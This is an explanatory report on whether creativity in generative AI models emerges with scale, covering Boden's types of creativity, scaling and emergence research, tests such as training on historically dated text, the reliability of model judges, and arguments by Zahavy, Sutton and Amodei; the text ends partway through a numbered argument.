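# Whether creativity emerges with scale in generative models, and what that means for the pace of AI-driven science

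## What creativity, scale and emergence mean

Generative models are computer programs that learn from large collections of text, images or other data and produce new material of the same kind. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether making these models larger is enough to make them creative.

Whether creativity emerges with scale matters for science because research needs new ideas as well as calculation and checking. If scale is enough, companies that pay for larger models are also paying for future discoveries, and one could try to forecast when those will arrive. If not, larger models may keep speeding up the routine parts of research while people still have to supply the ideas, at least until someone finds what else creativity requires.

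### Creativity

Most definitions of creativity require both novelty and value. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) defines it as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable, where an "idea" can be a theory, a painting or a jet engine. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI methods for proposing research ideas, notes that novel proposals are arbitrary or incoherent if they lack value, while valuable ones that lack novelty are small or redundant additions. Many researchers also require surprise. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares this to the requirement in patent law that an invention not be obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field, in addition to being useful and previously undisclosed.

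"Novel" is ambiguous. Boden separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. A student who rediscovers an old theorem unaided is creative in the personal sense only. Scientists are rewarded for ideas that are new to everyone, which is hard to show for a model whose training data included much of what people have published.

Boden is best known for dividing creativity into three types. Combinatorial creativity combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Her scientific examples are analogies between fields: William Harvey described the heart as a pump, and Bohr and Rutherford pictured the atom as a small solar system.

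Exploratory creativity means finding new possibilities within the existing rules of a field. Boden uses the term "conceptual space" for the range of ideas those rules allow. A mathematician who uses accepted methods to find a new proof about triangles from Euclid's axioms is exploring such a space. Most good science is exploratory, and according to Boden, even Crick and Watson spent most of their time on this kind of work.

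Transformational creativity changes the rules of a field so that ideas it excluded become possible. In Euclid's geometry, exactly one parallel to a given line passes through any point outside it. In the nineteenth century, Gauss, Bolyai and Lobachevsky dropped that assumption and found a consistent geometry in which many parallels pass through the point and the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. Nobody could have reached this geometry by proving more theorems from Euclid's axioms. Boden's own example is Friedrich von Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring, which overturned chemists' assumption that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms.

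In *Precis of The creative mind*, Boden (1994) proposes that an idea has the deeper kind of originality if the old rules could not have produced it. A sentence that nobody has ever spoken is new, but English grammar already allowed it. The test only works relative to a stated set of rules, and even then the boundary is blurred, because a trivial rule change also makes something possible that was impossible before. Boden therefore counts superficial changes as exploration and judges case by case how deep a change goes. As a result, two people can agree on every fact about an AI result and still disagree about whether it is transformational.

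A system could also produce all three types of idea while a person chose the problem and picked the few good results from many bad ones. This report uses *full creativity*, which is not a standard term, to mean that a system produces all three types of creativity, chooses the problems itself and recognises which results matter. Franceschelli and Musolesi cite Einstein and Infeld's view that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it. Boden wrote in 2009 that a computer can make new combinations endlessly, but that it is difficult to prune them so that most are interesting. Pruning requires rich knowledge of the world, which AI systems lacked at the time, so she ranked combinatorial creativity as the hardest of the three types for AI. Training on a large part of the web plausibly supplies some of that knowledge.

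### Training and scale

Developers train a language model on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in the tokens so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. The training program then computes a penalty called the loss, equal to −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. To write new text, software draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

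Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn by estimating noise. The training program adds random noise to a picture, sometimes a little and sometimes enough to hide the picture completely. The model receives the noisy version, usually with a caption, and estimates what noise the program added. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise, and the program adjusts the parameters much as it does for a language model. To make a new image, software starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise in many small steps, leaving a picture that fits the caption.

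*Scale* covers model size, training data and training compute, and "larger" can refer to any of the three. *Model size* is the number of parameters. *Training data* is the material the model learns from. *Training compute* is the amount of arithmetic used in training, which grows with both model size and the quantity of data. Model size and training compute don't always rise together. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that Chinchilla, a language model from the company DeepMind, has a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's earlier Gopher but took similar training compute.

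A *base model* has only learned to predict its data. *Post-training* is later training that makes a base model follow instructions, match human preferences or solve problems. It often uses reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good outputs and adjusts the parameters to make them more likely. *Inference compute* is the computation used to run the finished model, for example on longer reasoning or more attempts at the same problem, and it does not change the parameters. Commercial models of different sizes usually differ in several of these respects, so it is hard to separate the effect of size from other causes.

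The best-established effect of scale is that it lowers the loss. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, summarise this as a power law in which loss on unseen data is proportional to compute raised to a negative exponent. The exponents they report from earlier work on vision, language and audio range from −0.07 to −0.35, so ten times the compute would cut the loss by about 15% to 55%. They call this the weak scaling hypothesis. Their strong scaling hypothesis adds that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the loss falls. They argue that nobody can refute it in this form, because it leaves open which abilities will appear and when. A prediction that creativity will emerge at some larger scale also cannot be refuted unless it includes a test for creativity and the scale at which a model should pass it.

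### Emergence

The usual vocabulary for the strong hypothesis comes from Wei and colleagues. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One of their examples is arithmetic. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) quotes scores on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion, and 80% for one with 175 billion.

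In 2023 three researchers at Stanford, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, objected that such jumps can come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose an answer has *L* tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *p*. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer then has

accuracy ≈ *p*^*L*

which stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply, even if *p* rises smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same arithmetic answers by how many digits were wrong, and the jump turned into steady improvement. With more test questions they also found that the small models had been above chance all along. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, over 92% of the claimed cases of emergence appeared under just two scoring rules, one that demands an exact match and one that gives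 a multiple-choice answer either full credit or none.

The same arithmetic applies to research. Imagine a discovery that needs 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and three models of increasing size.

| Chance that each step succeeds | Steps that succeed, on average | Chance that all 20 succeed | Average attempts per complete success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 14.0 | 0.08% | about 1,250 |
| 0.90 | 18.0 | 12% | about 8 |
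| 0.97 | 19.4 | 54% | about 2 |

The number of successful steps would rise modestly, from 14 to 19.4. But the smallest model would make almost no discoveries, while the largest would succeed on about half its tries. Someone who counted only discoveries might well report that an ability had appeared.

The objection explains the jump, but the jump still matters. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports Jason Wei's reply that in arithmetic only the right answer matters, and a proof with one false step out of 20 is likewise not a proof. The objection from Schaeffer and colleagues mainly shows that anyone who had measured the single steps could have predicted the jump. Their formula also assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, which they concede is untrue of tokens. The assumption is probably even less accurate for research, where one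 bad assumption can spoil everything after it and a careful researcher goes back to fix mistakes.

Later experiments suggest that scoring is only part of the explanation. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 language models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same body of text. On four of their twelve tests, which were school or professional examinations or mathematical word problems, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold remained when they rescored the two examination tests with measures that give partial credit, such as the probability the model assigned to the correct choice. Models with equal loss also performed alike whatever their size, so a smaller model trained on more data could match a larger one. If creativity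 behaved the same way, making models larger would be only one way to achieve it.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random numbers used to start training. They taught the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results split into two groups, models that could add them and models that mostly could not, and the split remained under a continuous measure of error. Below a minimum size no model succeeded. Above it, the share of successful models rose fairly gradually with size. An experimenter who trains only one model at each size, as is usual because training is expensive, would see a sudden jump wherever a model happened to succeed after smaller ones had failed.

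Krakauer and colleagues argue that in the study of complex systems, "emergence" means that a system has reorganised internally in a way that allows a simpler description of it, and that a leap in a test score is no evidence of this. Some evidence of internal change exists for very simple skills, though these are far short of having an idea. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed models of up to 410 million parameters through training. They found that the ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, together with new patterns in how the model draws on earlier tokens. Copying those patterns into a version of the model from just before the jump transferred most of the ability. Larger models acquired the ability earlier on average and more reliably.

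### Three possible answers

Creativity might appear suddenly as models grow, so that models below some size lack it, models above that size have it, and the smaller models' results don't predict the change. It might instead improve gradually with size. The two are easy to confuse because gradual improvement in the single steps of research can produce an abrupt rise in finished discoveries. A burst of AI discoveries would therefore not show which is true unless the steps were also measured.

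The remaining possibility is that creativity needs something other than size, perhaps a different training objective, more post-training, a search through many attempts, or contact with experiments. In the 20-step example, one step would have a success rate of zero at any model size, so the chance of the whole discovery would also be zero, however good the model became at the other nineteen. Franceschelli and Musolesi take a similar view of transformational creativity. They credit present AI agents with combinatorial and exploratory results but argue that a probabilistic model of human language does not break out of the rules it has learned. Shahhosseini and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that training by next-token prediction may limit how creative a model can be in science.

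Claims that scale will not help have failed before, so a lack of improvement across the models of one period is weak evidence that larger models will never do better. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, given one worked example. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame. Wei and colleagues point out that Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the major redesign that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

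The answer may also differ between types of creativity. Models could get steadily better at combining ideas as they absorb more knowledge, while changing the rules of a field or choosing which problems deserve the effort could depend on something else.

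## What evidence would count for or against

The claim that creativity emerges with model size means that larger models produce new and valuable ideas that smaller ones do not, and that size is the reason. One impressive idea from a large model does not establish either part. The idea may have been in the training data or been the best of thousands of attempts, or a person may have done the creative part by choosing the problem and picking out the good answer.

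### Models that differ only in size

The most direct test is to train models that differ only in their number of parameters, using the same data and method, and then give each the same creative task and inference compute. An unpredicted jump in scores at some size would support sudden emergence, and a steady rise would support gradual improvement. Flat scores across a wide range of sizes would be evidence that size doesn't increase creativity, at least within that range. Scoring rules and luck in training can both produce false jumps, as Schaeffer, Zhao and their colleagues showed, so the experimenter should also score the individual steps of the task and train several models at each size.

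Training compute rises with model size, so the experimenter should also compare models of different sizes at equal loss, as Du and colleagues did. If models with equal loss were equally creative, size would matter only because it lowers the loss.

Comparisons between companies' most capable released models are weak evidence on whether creativity emerges with scale. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter counts for their leading models, so outsiders cannot rank them by size. A new release usually also brings new training data, different post-training and more inference compute.

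In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) used a benchmark called RQ-Bench to test six released models. They gave each model the background literature behind published computer-science papers and asked it for five research questions. Two of the six models also served as judges, comparing these questions with the one the human authors had pursued. Both judges rated a model's best question less obvious than the human authors' in 20% of cases for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, the lowest share, and 49% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the highest. Scores did not consistently rise with model size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with about 20 billion parameters, reached 32%, while Qwen3-30B has about 30 billion. Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion, did as well as the company's commercial Gemini 3.1 Pro. Differences in training probably explain much of the spread,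 and the judges' scores are also doubtful, for reasons given below.

### Sources, attempts and human help

Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, start from the principle that a paper is novel only relative to some body of earlier work. Showing that a generative model's idea is new therefore requires comparing it with earlier work, including everything in the model's training data, which companies rarely release. If a larger model's best ideas have close sources in that data, its advantage over smaller models may be better memory.

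A search that finds no source for an idea is weaker evidence of novelty than it seems. Liu and Zhai tested ten automatic novelty measures by planting a paper's content in the earlier literature and checking whether the paper's novelty score fell, as it should. Two measures based on similarity of meaning detected exact and reworded copies of a whole paper almost every time. When they reworded a quarter of the paper's claims and scattered them among other papers, the same two measures gave a lower score in only 66% and 53% of cases. So an idea that a model assembled from several sources could easily pass as new.

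The tester should also choose the problems in advance and count every attempt, as some tests on open problems now do. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model's chance of success per attempt, *p*, is 0.1%, it has a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in a thousand. The same model could therefore look hopeless or brilliant depending on how long a company ran it, unless the company also reports the number of attempts. If creativity emerges with model size, larger models should succeed more often *per attempt*. If they succeed more often only because their owners run them longer, the cause is inference compute.

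Testing for full creativity also requires a record of who chose the problem and who recognised the result. Franceschelli and Musolesi report a strong correlation between the creativity of a prompt and the creativity of the output, so a good result may owe a lot to the person who wrote the prompt. The record should include the prompts, the hints and the discarded outputs. Evidence that larger models needed less human help would support emergence, while evidence that models of every size needed the same amount would count against it.

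### The dated-knowledge test

In a dated-knowledge test, developers train a model only on texts written up to a given year, then ask it for something people discovered later. If no later texts slipped into the training data, the model cannot have read the answer. Evaluators also already know the right answer, so they don't have to guess whether an idea will prove important.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version of this test in February 2026. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would train a system on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said success would amount to artificial general intelligence. A 1911 corpus would contain Einstein's 1905 work on special relativity and his early work on gravity, so the model would start with roughly what Einstein knew in 1911.

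Nobody appears to have passed this test or run it at the scale of a frontier model. The nearest attempt is Machina Mirabilis, a language model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on texts from before 1900. 张 (2026) describes the results in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that draws on reporting by *Nature*. Hla gave the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and hoped it would arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. It once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly produced plausible period language without the physics. Hla had also supplied Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator, a main idea behind general relativity, so he would have deserved some of the credit if the model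 had reached that theory.

These failures are weak evidence about whether much larger models would succeed. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (September 2026), one of the largest models of this kind is talkie, which was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. It has 13 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as GPT-3. Its developers, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, estimate in *Introducing talkie* (2026) that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model at about the level of the original ChatGPT. A 1911 cutoff would leave less text to train on.

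Old text is also worse training data because software has to transcribe it from scanned pages and makes errors. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on raw software transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same compute. Cleaning up the errors raised this to about 70%. They also trained a "modern twin" of talkie on text from the web, using the same architecture and training compute. The twin did better on average, even after they removed questions that a person in 1930 could not have understood. If a model trained on old text fails to rediscover something, the cause could therefore be poor data as easily as a limit on creativity.

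Levine and colleagues came closest to testing models with a training cutoff date at different scales. They trained pairs of models, one on pre-1931 text and one on the web, with increasing amounts of compute. They then showed each model a few Python programs and gave it 100 chances at each new problem. The historical models did far worse than the modern ones but improved slowly and steadily with scale. Their correct programs were all single lines or small changes to an example. One turned an encoding program into a decoding program by changing a plus to a minus. This is some evidence that models improve gradually with scale on material outside their training data, though these steps are tiny compared with a discovery.

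### Leakage

The weak point of the dated-knowledge test is leakage of later knowledge into the training data. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* lists ordinary ways this happens: a 1925 book gains a new preface in 1960, a library catalogue gives the wrong date, or an editor adds footnotes to an old text. Levine and colleagues filtered their data for anachronisms with software, but an early talkie model still named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the 13-billion-parameter version contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. 张 adds that the model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly.

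Post-training is another route for modern influence. Levine and colleagues used two modern models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade talkie's answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that such feedback shapes its behaviour anachronistically. *Time Machine Experiments* notes that telling a modern model to pretend it is in an earlier year, such as 1911, doesn't reliably remove later knowledge either, especially when that knowledge is related to the question only through cause and effect.

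Leakage is hard to measure as well. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM, which has a 1913 cutoff, and tests it and similar models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. One measure is surprise, or how improbable the model rates a description of an event, which should rise for events after the cutoff. The other is whether the model can answer questions about events it should not know. But a rise in surprise does not prove that the cutoff held. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a classical Chinese model, reports a similar rise in other models of older text whether or not their texts stopped at 1840, including one whose training data contained the work used as the test. Neither measure would detect a single footnote on relativity in a physics textbook, which is the kind of leak that matters most here.

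A model's failure is more trustworthy evidence than its success, because any leak of the answer into its training data would have helped it succeed. A success will remain suspect until someone searches the training data for leaks and repeats the result without the suspect documents.

Another option is to remove knowledge from a modern model. In *Unlearning as Ablation*, Yang (2025) proposes deleting a known result and everything that implies it, including its supporting lemmas and paraphrases, then asking the model to derive the result again from permitted axioms. Testers could apply this to a full-size model with good data. The paper reports no experiment, and testers would still have to show that the deletion was complete and had not also removed the knowledge needed for an honest derivation.

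*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests avoiding history altogether by giving AI systems invented worlds with hidden laws and checking whether they can find simple theories of them. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues have tried something close to this with an AI model of orbits. As 张 reports, they gave it many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something from them, but it produced a different law for each system, and every one was wrong. Success would have meant finding a single correct law. The result concerns one specialised model, so it does not show what a larger or differently trained one would do.

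Testers can also break discovery into stages. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) separates finding a regularity, stating it so that others can apply it, predicting from it and reviewing the result. Separate scores for these stages would help testers distinguish a sudden new ability from steady progress in all the stages at once.

### How far to trust automatic judges

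Many studies of AI creativity use language models as judges because human experts are slow and expensive. If those judges give higher scores to the style of larger models, novelty scores could rise with model size without any rise in novelty.

RQ-Bench, a benchmark of 1,434 research questions reconstructed from 746 papers, shows how large the error can be. When the two model judges scored questions one at a time, both rated GPT-5.5's best question less obvious than the one from the paper in 27% of cases. When they saw the same questions side by side, the figure rose to 49%. Sinhahajari and colleagues then asked two human experts to compare 50 pairs without knowing which question came from the model.

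| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts preferred the authors' question even though the model had five tries and the authors had one. They described many of the generated questions as narrow and tied too closely to the background papers. The judges could detect some of this when asked directly. On a scale from 0 to 3 for dependence on a single source, Gemini gave the authors' questions an average of 0.47 and the models' questions between 1.00 and 1.55.

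The experts are also an imperfect standard. They agreed on 60% of the pairs, but two people with the same overall preferences would agree on about 49% without reading the questions. The authors' questions also came from successful papers, and a language model had worded them using information about what each paper went on to achieve. The comparison is good evidence that these model judges can't replace experts, but weaker evidence about how creative GPT-5.5 is.

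*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, October 2026) found that a judge's verdicts on the same ideas can also change with the wording of its prompt. The study tested six judges on ideas from submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and on ideas generated by a language model. Telling a judge that reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, without saying which, could change its verdict on more than half the pairs and move its accuracy by over 50 percentage points. Removing a warning against trivial ideas raised GPT-5.4's score on the human-written ideas by 10 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 6.7. Longer reasoning and access to related papers helped little.

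Their accuracy figures need some caution. Sternlicht and colleagues took the "novel" ideas from top-rated accepted papers and the human ideas labelled "less novel" from low-rated rejected ones. Liu and Zhai found that novelty scores in ICLR reviews from earlier years are hard to separate from reviewers' views of a paper's overall quality, so a judge might do well by recognising good papers rather than novel ideas. The instability does not depend on those labels, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair cannot both be right.

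Judges' novelty ratings can also be compared with the papers researchers went on to publish. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Jiang in which model judges' ratings disagreed with those later papers. Later papers are an imperfect measure too, since they don't include good ideas that nobody took up.

Automatic checks do better when they only have to detect whether an idea has already been published. Liu and colleagues disguised 95 recent papers as 380 new-looking proposals and built a checker that compares a proposal with earlier work claim by claim. It caught 97% of the disguised papers and wrongly rejected 1.5% of 400 generated ideas that researchers later carried out at least in part. But for the disguised papers, the checker searched a pool of at most 20 papers that included the source. Finding the source among millions of papers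 is harder, and a proposal that passes the check may still be worthless.

### Can anyone test for it?

Franceschelli and Musolesi doubt that anyone can test systematically for transformational creativity, and call the problem "potentially unsolvable". They discuss a test in which the training examples vary along a fixed number of dimensions and the right answer requires one more. For example, a model that has only seen shapes on a flat page might have to work out what happens in space. They object that whoever designs such a test must first think of the extra dimension, which is itself a transformational act. The designer would also have to think of a new one for every new field. They conclude that people will most likely recognise this kind of creativity only after it appears, such as when an AI agent invents a new style of programming or a new non-Euclidean geometry.

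The objection holds for a general test that works in every field, but testers can use transformations from history instead of inventing their own. A model trained only on geometry from before Gauss, Bolyai and Lobachevsky could be asked what follows if the parallel postulate is false. A stronger test would give the model only the geometry and check whether it questions the postulate unprompted. Such tests cover only changes that people have already made, and judging how deep a change goes still requires Boden's case-by-case assessment. But repeated success on several historical cases, with uncontaminated training data, would be hard to dismiss.

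The American research organisation RAND published *We'll Be Arguing for Years* in June 2025. It predicts that experts will keep disagreeing about whether language models make discoveries, because "novel" and "useful" are vague and researchers' sense of what is interesting depends partly on taste and fashion. It is easy to produce correct results by chaining known facts together, but hard to find one that matters. It may also be impossible to say who deserves credit for an idea that a scientist has discussed with a model many times.

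Some of that disagreement can be avoided by choosing problems that were famous before the model tried them, so that nobody has to decide afterwards whether they were interesting. A verifier can settle whether the answer is right, and a complete log can show who contributed what. In May 2026 an AI system disproved a roughly 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. 张 reports that Mullainathan called the result a real conceptual advance that introduced some small new abstractions but still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. RAND's prediction partly holds, since people can still argue about what kind of creativity this was, although they no longer argue about whether the question was worth asking.

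### Tests and outcomes

The outcomes below assume that testers check the results with a verifier or with experts who do not know which model produced them.

| Test | Would support emergence with size | Would tell against it |
|---|---|---|
| Models of one family that differ only in size | Small models fail and large ones succeed, without warning from the small models' scores; a steady rise supports gradual improvement instead | Scores stay flat over a wide range of sizes |
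| Comparison with the training data | Larger models produce more good ideas that have no close source | The good ideas trace back to the data |
| Problems fixed in advance, all attempts counted | Success per attempt rises with size | Only the number of attempts explains the successes |
| Record of who chose and who selected | Larger models need less human help | People choose the problems and pick the results at every size |
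| Dated knowledge, at several sizes | Larger models reach the later discovery and smaller ones do not, with no leak found | All sizes fail despite ample clean text, or success disappears once testers remove leaked documents |
| Artificial worlds with hidden laws | Larger models find one law that holds everywhere | Every size produces a separate, wrong law for each case |

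## Arguments in principle about prediction and new ideas

Some writers think the way generative models learn is enough to determine whether they can be creative. Most of their arguments concern language models and start from the fact that a base model only learns to predict text. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that discovery requires something prediction doesn't provide. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that better prediction may provide it.

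### Patel's question

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why language models, which had memorised nearly all of human knowledge, had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel said that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure.

The implied argument is that a person with this much knowledge would make discoveries, and that models, which have the knowledge but have made no discoveries, must lack something else. Nobody can check the claim about people, since no person has ever memorised so much. Amodei answered that the models were not yet skilled enough to put the facts together, and that this would "change with the scaling". He did not really explain why their far greater knowledge had not already made up for the lack of skill.

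The economist Alex Tabarrok joked in 2023 that the models had made such connections but nobody had asked for them. By February 2025, in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question*, he was less sure and passed on Patel's report that nobody had given a good answer. The AI researcher Abram Demski also asked publicly for examples of insights from language models that had helped a research project and seemed absent from the training data. Cole Wyeth, whose scepticism had prompted the request, predicted there would be none.

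In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *Grant Sanderson*, a Dwarkesh Podcast episode recorded afterwards, Patel accepts this as the kind of discovery he had asked for and admits he is "totally moving the goalpost". He now wants models to come up with interesting problems, or with new concepts that create or unify fields, which is close to asking for full creativity.

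The result does not show that Amodei was right about scaling. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the model as internal and unavailable to the public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model's size.

Patel's guest, the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson, doubts that anyone could turn the new demands into a benchmark. His example is group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. Niels Henrik Abel had already proved that no general formula solves fifth-degree equations when Évariste Galois began studying the symmetries behind such equations. Reviewers rejected Galois's papers, other mathematicians took decades to turn his notes into a theory, and physicists found some of its most striking uses only in the twentieth century. Galois would have scored very low on a test that counted only solved problems.

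It is also unclear why AI has sped up discovery in some fields much more than in others. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, points to researchers who reported new best results on all five optimisation problems they tried, using a simple model and very little inference compute. METR finds it puzzling that such methods have not sped up progress more widely. One explanation it considers is that people have spent far more on AI searches in some areas, such as finding software vulnerabilities.

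### Zahavy's argument from abduction

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, borrows the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction applies a known rule to a case. If rain wets the street and it rained, then the street is wet. Induction infers the rule from many cases of rain and wet streets. Abduction guesses an explanation for a surprising observation. If the street is wet, perhaps it rained. Zahavy also counts inventing a new rule to explain an observation as abduction.

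His case study is general relativity. In 1907 Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate. Its one known failure was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. Einstein started instead from the thought that a person falling off a roof feels no gravity. He also imagined a physicist inside an elevator accelerating through empty space. Objects the physicist drops all seem to fall at the same rate, whatever they are made of, as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, an idea physicists call the equivalence principle.

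Einstein did not work out the equations until November 1915. He and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close in 1913, but they abandoned their best candidate because they wrongly believed that it contradicted Newton's law where gravity is weak.

Zahavy's argument runs as follows:

1. Induction could not have produced general relativity, because Newton's theory left almost no errors to learn from.
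2. Deduction could not have produced it either, because deduction needs axioms to start from and the equivalence principle was a new axiom.
3. Einstein reached the principle by abduction from an imagined physical experience.
4. Language models can do induction and deduction, but they have no physical experience to imagine with.
5. Therefore a language model could not have invented general relativity.

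Zahavy calls this limit structural, so a larger model of the same kind would not overcome it. He is more optimistic about the later stages, and thinks a current model given Einstein's 1915 assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity and catch errors like the one Einstein made in 1913.

The claim that there was nothing to learn from is weaker than it looks, because a language model learns from what physicists write as well as from any measurements they report. Physicists had written a good deal about the clash between Newton's forces, which act at a distance, and Maxwell's theory of fields. Zahavy himself says that this clash motivated Einstein and that a modern AI could plausibly spot it. His argument therefore depends on whether a model could find the right axiom to resolve the clash.

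Here Zahavy relies on Einstein's descriptions of his own thinking, including the remark that words seemed to play no part in it. This is evidence of how Einstein reached his theory, but there may have been other routes to it. Experiments had already shown that inertial mass and gravitational mass agree to about one part in a billion. A model with only a written report of this result might still produce the hypothesis that gravity and inertia are the same thing.

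Zahavy also weakens his own claim that language models lack abduction. He counts it as an abductive leap to solve an ARC-AGI puzzle, which requires inferring a hidden rule from two to five examples and applying it to a new case. A language model that solves such puzzles can therefore do abduction in his sense. This leaves his narrower claim that language models can't run the kind of physical simulation that led to the equivalence principle.

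His remedy is a world model, a system that simulates how an environment changes. It would have to be physically consistent and allow the AI to intervene. He thinks a video generator such as Google's Veo is not enough, since it shows an apple falling only because unsupported objects usually fall in its training videos. He sees more promise in Genie, which generates environments that an agent can act in. To repeat Einstein's experiment, an AI would need to cut the elevator cable and see what happens.

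A simulator would provide the experience but not the axiom. Zahavy calls the step from simulation to axioms the main bottleneck, but he doesn't explain how an AI would take it. Mullainathan and his colleagues trained a model on simulated orbits, and it produced a different wrong law for each planetary system, which suggests that this step is hard.

Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences and expects mathematics to need a different kind of simulation. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 therefore do not refute his proposal.

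### Sutton's argument from evaluation

Sutton thinks pure generative AI mainly lacks evaluation. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports a 2026 talk in which he describes discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention. A system must generate different options, test them and keep the ones that work. Evolution and the scientific method both work this way.

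Generative models produce varied outputs because software samples them at random. But in Sutton's view, training a model to imitate examples does not teach it which of its new outputs are good. Good outputs usually owe their quality to the source material, which cannot guarantee the quality of a truly new output. A model may produce a good new idea, but the idea is lost if nobody recognises it. Sutton concludes that generative AI on its own cannot make discoveries.

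Discovery almost certainly needs evaluation, and Boden makes much the same point about pruning new combinations. But imitation may teach some evaluation. Training text includes reviews, corrections and explanations of why ideas failed, so a model that predicts this text well must learn something about judging ideas. It may not learn enough so far, since both model judges that Sinhahajari and colleagues tested preferred GPT-5.5's research questions more often than the human experts did.

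Sutton's conclusion also does not apply to systems that add some form of evaluation, such as checking whether a game was won, a proof is valid or a program passes its tests. He says that AlphaGo, AlphaProof and Claude Code are capable of true creativity for this reason. A discovery by a language model with a verifier would therefore support his account.

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), Patel summarises Sutton's separate objection that language models cannot learn on the job after training, so they will need a new architecture however much developers scale them. Patel countered that language models might be the foundation for this kind of learning.

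### The case for prediction

In the 2023 interview, Amodei suggested that the last small gains in prediction may be the difference between a physics paper as Einstein would have written it and one by some other physicist. The argument behind this has four steps:

1. What scientists write depends on how they reason.
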